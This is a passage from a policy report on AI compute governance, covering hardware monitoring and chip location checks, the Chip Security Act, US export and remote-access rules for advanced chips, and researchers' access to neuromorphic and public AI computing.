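Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A site that does the same computation with a tenth of the electricity therefore gives off a tenth of the heat, and is harder to find with infrared cameras. It also needs fewer of the cooling units and transformers that show up in satellite images. For a small training run, there may be almost nothing to see. The taxonomy cites a figure of 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, for training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022. At ten times the efficiency, the average would be 15 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers use.

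Power use also doesn't reveal what a site is computing. Climate simulations and financial models can draw as much power as AI training, and the taxonomy found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that combines power use with network traffic and processor activity does better, and in one dataset it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model.

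Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would find nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Researchers also haven't systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work. Spiking chips might make its classifications less accurate still, because their power use rises and falls with their input.

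Developers can also split a training run between sites. BLOOM's training took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but some newer methods need much less communication. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. According to the taxonomy, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can train the largest models. If they can, more efficient hardware would make each site even harder to notice.

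### Checking where chips are

As power and heat become less informative, inspectors will have to rely more on the chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check works. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time to reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

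distance ≤ speed of light × time to reply / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can cause the same delay. A smuggler can easily make a chip seem farther away, but to make it seem closer, they would have to extract its secret key and use it on another machine near the server.

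Checks that estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server work equally well on efficient chips, because the reply time doesn't depend on the chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But a chip has to be online to reply. Officials would also need a register of chips and their approved locations, so that they could investigate chips that stopped replying.

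In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced optional monitoring software for data centres and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The software estimates a GPU's location from communication delays, about as accurately as an internet address can, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling.

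TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it. The number of GPUs covered equals only about 2% of the 4.5 million chips that McGuire estimates NVIDIA made in 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this number doesn't measure how much smuggling the tool prevents. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, which could find missing chips even if nobody has installed the software.

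### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on AI chips. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licence holders would also have had to report credible evidence that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031.

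Later drafts are more flexible about the method. A June 2026 version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) allows a year and requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee website would have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that still controlled the chips. A law worded this way might not require any change to the chips.

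The Chip Security Act gained support in November 2026 after new allegations about the Singapore company Megaspeed. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe a push by both parties to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Korea Times reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Act is therefore likely to become law, but Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

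The Senate's original text covers 3A090 chips, computers that contain them, and a few related or successor entries on the control list. NorthPole and Loihi 2 fall below the 3A090 limits, so neither would need a location check. Leaving them out is sensible for now because neither chip can train a large model. It also means that makers of sensors and wearables do not have to add a tracking system to chips that run on milliwatts.

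### Counting operations on the chip

A location check can't show what a chip is doing, so researchers have proposed meters inside the chip that count its operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three designs. The cheapest would adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but these were meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the firmware. Another would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor all the data going in and out. The third would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would disable part of the chip unless the block regularly received permission to let it run.

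The scattered blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion and just under 2% of NorthPole's 22 billion. However, according to the taxonomy, 40,000 transistors probably don't leave enough room for good protection against physical attacks.

An operation counter still measures computation accurately when chips become more efficient, unlike an electricity meter. The taxonomy focuses on conventional accelerators and doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic or optical chips, but a digital spiking chip could count its additions and weight updates in a similar way. An analog chip would be harder to meter because one electrical current can add up many products at once. Its designer could still count how many times the chip's grid of devices ran and multiply by the number of devices.

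The main obstacle is time. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the efficiency of leading AI chips keeps growing by 40% a year, it will be 6 to 15 times today's level by then. Power monitoring may therefore lose most of its value before on-chip meters are ready to replace it. In the meantime, inspectors could use sales records, cloud providers' billing data and visits to known sites, which are all available now.

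### Privacy and security objections

A meter or location check gives outsiders information about a company's work. Billing records and chip telemetry could reveal when a laboratory is training a new model, which a government or competitor might value knowing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses secure areas inside a chip that could prove a claim, such as the number of operations in a training run, without revealing the model or the data. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from similar areas in Intel's processors. The H100's secure area was designed for cloud customers who share a machine, and doesn't protect the chip from an owner who can open it.

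According to the taxonomy, protection doesn't have to be perfect. A company that wants to avoid reporting will usually give up if cheating costs more than complying. A government laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but breaking into thousands would be too expensive, and inspectors might later find the damage. The taxonomy considers a hidden flaw added at the factory more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run.

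Off-switches raise the strongest objections. In one proposal, a GPU would fall to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired, and officials could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip. Anyone who stole the signing keys could use the same system against a hospital or a power company. Other countries would also have to trust the United States not to slow down their data centres during a trade dispute. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone can use such a switch, but no one has worked out a detailed design. The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require off-switches, but it directs the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work and whether such mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities.

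Extending these controls to low-power chips would make the privacy problem much worse. The location of an H100 usually reveals only which data centre it is in. A chip in a hearing aid or medical implant goes wherever its owner does, so a government that checked the chip's location would be tracking the owner too.

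## Which countries and companies may buy or rent advanced AI chips

A company outside the United States that wants a chip like the H100 may need an American licence because of where it will install the chip or where its parent company is headquartered. Since 19 November 2026, it may also need one because of who will use the chip over the internet. BIS claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to National Law Review, such a chip stays under that authority after someone builds it into a foreign server.

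### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first rule, which created entry 3A090 in October 2022, targeted China. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

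Traders could still send chips to China through other countries. In October 2023 BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that from November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule applied to sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, for example, but not to sales to a German company there.

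BIS also tried to ease access for foreign data centres it trusted. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data centre could apply for advance approval so that its suppliers would not need a separate licence for each shipment.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have replaced this patchwork with a worldwide quota system. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to Allied rationing in the First World War and describes three groups of countries:

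| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | A group led by the United States | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle tier | India, Israel, Poland, United Arab Emirates | A cap on total TPP for each country |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran | None |

Companies in a middle-tier country would have competed for its quota unless BIS approved them individually. An approved company could have obtained more than six times the computing power in its country's entire quota. BIS would not have let a trusted company from an allied country place more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of some advanced closed models.

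Industry and American allies protested against the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement to another part of the regulations, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice.

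### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to export advanced chips to China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

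The change took effect on 15 January with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now considers applications case by case and can still refuse them.

The limits are just high enough to include the two chips BIS gives as examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is well above the limit, so BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for it.

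The bandwidth limit partly fills a gap in 3A090, which has no threshold for processors' memory speed. But the limit covers only DRAM bandwidth, so a chip that keeps all its weights in on-chip SRAM, as Groq's does, could meet it however fast its memory was. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a manufacturer couldn't design a new chip to exploit the omission of SRAM.

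Exporters must also limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 200,000 H200s, for example, China and Macau can receive up to 100,000. China's share of all new computing power would be much smaller than its share of H200s, because American companies also buy newer chips. The cap also rules out chips made specially for China, because they would have no American sales.

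The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any American order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This partly addresses the Institute for Progress's objection that every Hopper chip for China uses scarce resources. The summary of the certification doesn't mention high-bandwidth memory, which was also scarce, though the promise not to delay American orders might cover some of the effect of using that memory for China's chips.

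The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. These checks depend heavily on the buyer's honesty. BIS has had trouble verifying how Chinese companies use American goods. In 2022 it made a government's sustained refusal to cooperate with inspections a reason to add companies to the Entity List, which places special restrictions on foreign organisations.

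Before export, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections. These tests can show whether a manufacturer is shipping faster chips than it declared, but not what the buyer does with them later.

The exporter must also state each chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP. BIS sets no limit on power, but an inspector could use this figure to estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity use.

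Only direct exports from the United States qualify. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to ship an H200 to China from another country, or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States first. This route may make the chips more expensive, because the US government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits at about the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

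BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that each form would take half an hour. Half an hour seems optimistic for an application that includes supply data, a list of remote users and arrangements for laboratory testing. A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, since the Chinese government can discourage its companies from buying.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

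Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. A Norwegian operator that rents 20 million TPP to a Chinese company can no longer receive new H100s without a licence, even though Norway is an American ally. BIS considers applications case by case.

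Lawyers' summaries leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing power a data centre provides to "a" company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". If each customer had its own limit, one data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 10 million TPP each. If they shared the limit, the data centre would need a licence after the second customer. Most other summaries also use the plural, which suggests a shared limit.

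Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a single system. A Chinese company might still avoid it by renting 10 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators and running a separate copy of a model at each site. The sites would not need to communicate, so they might not count as linked. It is less clear how BIS would treat a customer who used software to train one model across all ten sites.

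The rule also covers later changes, so if the Norwegian operator installs its chips for local customers and starts serving a large Chinese customer two years later, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already exceeded the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way on 19 November can arrive under the old rules until 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

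### Ownership checks and intermediaries

Before a sale, the supplier must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight explain. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to ask questions, because they can't use ignorance as a defence.

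Suppliers also need to check whom their direct customers serve. If a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents a large cluster and trains a model for a company in Beijing, BIS treats this as computing "for" the Beijing company. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's introduction extends the same reasoning to customers that provide advanced AI models to companies from embargoed countries. A broad reading could include a foreign developer that sells Chinese businesses access to its model, though BIS may not intend that.

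A data centre may find these questions hard to answer. It can look up a customer's registered owners, but they may hold shares for someone else, and the customer may not want to reveal its own clients. The supplier then has to judge the data centre's answers without dealing with those customers directly. Large chipmakers and cloud companies can hire compliance staff to do this, while small server companies may turn away unfamiliar customers instead.

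### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre doesn't need the new licence for computing power it provides exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content, but it has to send BIS an online report. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* points out. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) expects the exemption to help some social media and online shopping companies.

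The exemption makes commercial sense, but it will be difficult to enforce. A cluster that ranks videos could later train a language model on the same GPUs. That change would require a licence, but BIS would first have to discover it. Power readings probably wouldn't help much, because recommender systems are often neural networks that also need training. BIS could learn more from records of the software that ran on the cluster, or from regular visits.

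### Five more countries and the United Arab Emirates

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It judges the risk of diversion in these countries to be higher than normal. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely the country works with American officials. About 45 countries now face a licence requirement of this kind, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting other senior officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

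American companies have an advantage in the five countries. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need this licence if the supplier files a monthly report listing the companies involved, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

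The United Arab Emirates has better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. If BIS has already approved the recipient and all the end users, the shipment needs no licence. This continues the favourable treatment the country received in July 2026.

The following table shows how these rules combine. It assumes H100-class chips, except where it names another product.

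| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| German company in Germany, no customers from embargoed countries | No |
| The same company, renting 20 million TPP to a Chinese customer | Yes, case by case |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes, presumption of refusal |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, case by case |
| American company in Malaysia, no large Chinese customers | No, but monthly reports |
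| Emirati company without advance approval | Yes, presumption of approval |
| Chinese company in China, buying H200s directly from the United States | Yes, case by case if it meets the January conditions |
| Chinese company in China, buying B200s | Yes, presumption of refusal |

The November rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and quotas, its control on model weights and the advance approval programme for data centres. The repeal removed Poland's quota, for example, which BIS had never enforced. BIS kept its authority over foreign-made advanced chips and a licence exception for companies that manufacture them.

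### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 chips × 700 watts ≈ 530 kilowatts

A whole site with this many H100s would draw about 1.3 megawatts. More efficient chips reduce the electricity needed to reach the limit:

| Chip | Chips needed for 12 million TPP | Power for the chips, kilowatts |
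|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 760 | 530 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 330 | 330 |
| Google TPU v7 | 325 | 195 |
| IBM NorthPole | 7,500 | 315–410 |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 44,000 | 100 |

The limit is low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model at one rented site. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 16-bit operations in a year, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A training run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips more than ten years.

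Better algorithms will weaken this protection. If their efficiency triples each year, then in a little over two years the same 760 chips, running for a year, will be able to match a training run that takes 10^26 operations today. If it increases tenfold each year, they will be able to do so in about one year. BIS would have to lower the limit regularly to keep equally capable models out of reach.

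Inference depends more on memory and precision. A data centre that replaced its H100s with H200s would have the same TPP but 43% faster memory. If it switched to B200s and 4-bit arithmetic, it could do twice as many operations per second within the limit as it could with H100s at 8 bits.

A chip with memory beside its arithmetic units, such as IBM's NorthPole, could gain even more. At the speeds in IBM's 2024 test, 12 million TPP of H100s serving 16 users each would produce 2.5 million tokens per second, while the same TPP of NorthPole cards would produce 13 million. The difference would probably be smaller if the H100s served more users at once or the model were larger.

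### Chips outside entry 3A090

The rental rule covers chips in 3A090 and computers in 4A090, except for separate high-bandwidth memory. NorthPole and Loihi 2 are below the limits for 3A090, so a data centre with only these chips wouldn't need this licence, whatever its size. A Chinese company could in theory rent 3,700 NorthPole cards in Singapore to run a trillion-parameter model. IBM doesn't offer such a service, so the gap matters little in practice today.

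The limit is harder to apply to a data centre with both kinds of chips. If the data centre provides Chinese customers with 10 million TPP from H100s and 5 million from NorthPole cards, it exceeds the limit only if BIS counts both. The lawyers' summaries don't address this, but BIS could settle it in the final version of the rule.

Conventional chips just below the 3A090 limits, such as NVIDIA's H20, are a more immediate problem. If an operator abroad rented 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company for inference, the cluster would have more memory bandwidth than 10,000 H100s, which is over 13 times as many H100s as the rule allows. BIS can notify a supplier that particular items present too great a risk and require a licence for them, but it would first have to know about the project.

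### Smuggling and enforcement

The November rule makes some smuggling routes harder to use, including the one through Singapore and Malaysia in the California cases. An exporter now needs a licence for a non-American buyer in either country, so officials can check the buyer before the chips leave. A smuggler can still lie on the application, or sell through a country that isn't on the list. And if renting becomes difficult, Chinese companies may pay more for smuggled chips.

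Illegal rentals will be harder to find than smuggled goods, because only data crosses a border. A site with 760 H100s is small, and officials can't identify its customers from its electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials would know from import records which sites to examine, but they would then need contracts, payment records and usage logs to find out who rented the chips.

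The United States also plans to pressure governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their exports to the United States. It can put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving American goods. These measures could persuade a country such as Malaysia to share records, but they could also lead its companies to look for suppliers outside American control.

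The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service it previously said was outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). BIS can reply that it is regulating the transfer and use of chips, which it already controls. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company installed years ago.

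BIS has added to the uncertainty by reinterpreting its older headquarters rule. It now says the rule always covered chips for a data centre where a company from an embargoed country had remote use of more than 50% of the computing power. BIS wants suppliers who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past projects contestable. A supplier who relied on the earlier advice about cloud services would have good reason to object, although that advice didn't specifically address a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer.

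BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

### Objections from industry and other countries

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Their lawyers have already pointed out that BIS hasn't explained how it will judge applications case by case, or what happens to a data centre that applies on time but has no answer after 90 days. The law firm Dechert warns lenders that a project may lose a large customer while it waits for a licence, and that the chips securing a loan may be worth less if the lender can't freely resell them.

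Chip designers also complain that foundries now need a licence to transfer chips in the main category of 3A090 if the designer isn't on BIS's approved or authorised lists. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries can become authorised. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for companies in Israel that BIS hasn't already approved.

The rules could affect efficient chips far below the performance limits. For example, a start-up in Singapore might design a small brain-inspired chip that only recognises gestures, to be made with an advanced manufacturing process. The November rule left its foundry fewer ways to show that the chip isn't a controlled data-centre product, so the start-up would generally have to seek approval from BIS.

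Chipmakers have objected more openly to the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed compulsory security mechanisms on chips, arguing that they were untested and potentially infeasible and could damage foreign customers' trust in American products (SIA, 2026). The association supports action against smuggling but objects to this method. Legal limits on rentals need no new hardware, but they also damage trust, because a foreign operator can't be sure that it will still be free to choose its customers after it has paid for its chips.

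Other governments objected to the Diffusion Rule mainly because it limited even friendly countries. The November rule affects fewer of them, but the five added countries have some of the same grounds for complaint, because their companies need permission to buy chips that American competitors can import freely. An American official could answer that the five countries were chosen because of diversion and can improve their chances by enforcing export controls. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it favours an American company with poor security over a careful Malaysian one.

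### Chinese and European controls

European cloud providers that use NVIDIA chips have to follow both American and EU rules. The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, and national authorities decide on licences. The EU and American lists share an old entry for neural and optical computers, 4A004, which both take from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2025 the EU added some advanced computing circuits to its list. The EU has no equivalent of the 12 million TPP limit on rentals.

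European law gives more weight to human rights in one respect, because authorities can require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may use them for internal repression. This could cover a camera system with a low-power recognition chip that is too slow to fall under 3A090. It would not necessarily cover the chip by itself, since the provision is for products specially designed for covert surveillance.

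China has had its own export control law since December 2020. In 2023 it used its strong position in raw materials by starting to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and optical components. Its restrictions on buying foreign chips matter more for access to AI computing, because a Chinese company that wants Nvidia H200 chips may need approval from both the US and Chinese governments.

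## Access for researchers, small firms and poorer countries

Most researchers never buy an advanced chip, so export licences affect them only indirectly. They apply for time on someone else's machine, and the owner decides who gets it. Brain-inspired machines usually belong to a company or a university, while public AI computing often belongs to a government programme with more applicants than it can serve.

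### Brain-inspired machines

Researchers get Intel's Loihi 2 chip through the Intel Neuromorphic Research Community (INRC) rather than buying it as an ordinary product. The community had more than 200 members when Intel announced its Hala Point machine. Intel's *Join the INRC* describes two kinds of membership. Research members can use the chips, but each project needs a leader with a permanent job at an established university, company or government laboratory. Affiliates can attend events but can't use the hardware. Intel judges each proposal on its likely impact and its chance of success.

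Most members use the chips over the internet, from anywhere in the world. Academics can also borrow a Loihi 2 system free for up to a year, and companies and government bodies can buy one. Intel gives priority to groups that have already built a spiking network, written it in Intel's Lava software and tested it in simulation or on the shared machines. These criteria favour groups that are ready to start, and don't cover whether the project could do harm.

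The legal agreement for universities and governments adds a little more screening. Intel requires members to follow American export law and forbids them to test how the chips perform at radiation levels above those normal on Earth. Intel doesn't explain the ban, but the export list has a separate threshold for chips that withstand radiation, and such tests would interest satellite and missile builders. Users of the shared machines also accept that Intel may monitor and record everything they do there. The agreement doesn't exclude military research, so an air force laboratory could join on the same terms as a civilian one.

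Members must show Intel any paper 30 days before publishing it, and Intel then has 15 days to ask them to remove confidential information. Intel promises not to use the review to suppress unfavourable results. It can also end the agreement for its own convenience with 30 days' notice, which is a serious risk for a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the chip.

Access to Intel's Loihi chips may be harder to get than the rules suggest. Hee-Yang, a researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, reported on Intel's forum that the application form was inactive and that nobody had answered an email. Another applicant had waited nearly two months for a reply. A few forum posts aren't enough to tell how common these problems are, but applicants whom Intel rejects or ignores can't get Loihi chips from another supplier.

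Access to SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg is easier. Both are available through EBRAINS, a non-profit association in Brussels that continues the computing services of the Human Brain Project. According to EBRAINS's *Getting access*, anyone with a free account can request a workspace with a test quota by email, and only large runs need a further request. All members of a workspace share its quota, according to EBRAINS's *Running simulations*.

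EBRAINS appears to check applicants more carefully than Intel does, judging by Intel's public instructions. Under its access policy (EBRAINS, 2022), applicants from a list of trusted institutions go through a simple procedure, while a committee reviews everyone else. Applicants with only a private email address may have to send a copy of an identity document and appear on a video call. EBRAINS can also refuse people because of their country, to comply with trade controls or sanctions.

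The policy excludes military research, and the general terms of EBRAINS (2020) allow only civil applications. The policy also reserves neuromorphic computing for brain research, which would exclude an engineer who wanted SpiNNaker for an ordinary AI product. These rules depend on what applicants say about their plans. Another clause forbids users to "disclose the results of any benchmark testing". If EBRAINS enforced it literally, a researcher couldn't publish how much energy a network used on SpiNNaker, which is one of the main things outsiders want to know.

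People who don't study the brain can get access in other ways. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, takes requests for SpiNNaker through two German programmes, one open to companies and the other only to universities. SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden, offers cloud access to the newer SpiNNaker 2. heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* puts the largest configuration at 0.3 quintillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, that equals the rated speed of about 150 H100s.

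The light checks are reasonable for now, because nobody can train a leading language model on these machines and a student who wants to simulate a few thousand neurons shouldn't need a background check. But SpiNNcloud's machine is large enough that the checks will need to be reconsidered if developers learn to train big models on spiking hardware.

### Public AI computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the largest American programme for researchers without their own GPUs. It began as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent, with a new operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new centre. NSF says that NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects.

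*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process. Projects need an AI component, and everyone on them must work through an eligible organisation and be physically in the United States, though most resources don't require American citizenship. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of the computing they need. At least two reviewers judge it on its fit with NAIRR's priorities, the team's readiness and experience, the feasibility of the method, and whether the team needs NAIRR's help. A committee then matches successful proposals to machines. Approval can take three months, but a smaller start-up project needs only an online form and gets an answer within two weeks.

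None of NAIRR's published criteria concerns misuse. Applicants have to mention restrictions such as export-controlled code or medical records, but reviewers don't score how dangerous the finished model could be. NAIRR has already supported work that could obviously be misused. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team in Louisiana that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. A safety review would probably have approved this defensive research, but the reviewers would have had to understand why it was worth doing.

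Other governments provide access to computing in different ways. Britain's AI Research Resource allocates time through calls for proposals. It includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 H100-class chips. The EU had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories" by late 2025. The factories offer free computing to European start-ups and small firms, with quick decisions on small requests and expert review of large ones. In India, private cloud companies supply the hardware and had made about 38,000 GPUs available by late 2025. The government pays up to 40% of the price for approved users, who pay the rest.

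All four schemes mainly serve people in the countries that pay for them. That is easy to defend to taxpayers, but it leaves out researchers in countries that can't afford a scheme of their own.

### How unequal access is

The five newest GPU systems that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR together have 1,360 H100-class chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 60 times as much computing power. At 40% utilisation, all 1,360 chips would need almost six years to do the 10^26 operations used in a recent leading training run.

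The gap for a typical team is wider, because hundreds of projects share these machines. NAIRR has supported about 300 new projects a year. If each lasted a year and they divided the H100s equally, each project would have four or five. This is a rough estimate, since some projects use older GPUs or commercial cloud credits, and the machines also serve other programmes.

The difference in budgets is similar. NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* puts NSF's award for the NAIRR operations centre at $35 million. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene will cost about 900 times as much. The award pays for coordination and support, not for chips, but all of it would buy only about 1,250 H100s.

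Researchers requested nearly three times the computing time available in the 2026 round of Australia's national merit scheme, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. They submitted 245 applications for more than 2.2 billion hours. The requests cover all kinds of science, not just AI, and applicants may ask for more than they need because they expect cuts.

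The gap between countries is wider still. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. A scientist in a country without one can rent GPUs abroad, but pays a foreign company in foreign currency and depends on that company's government to keep allowing the rental.

### Five grounds for allocation

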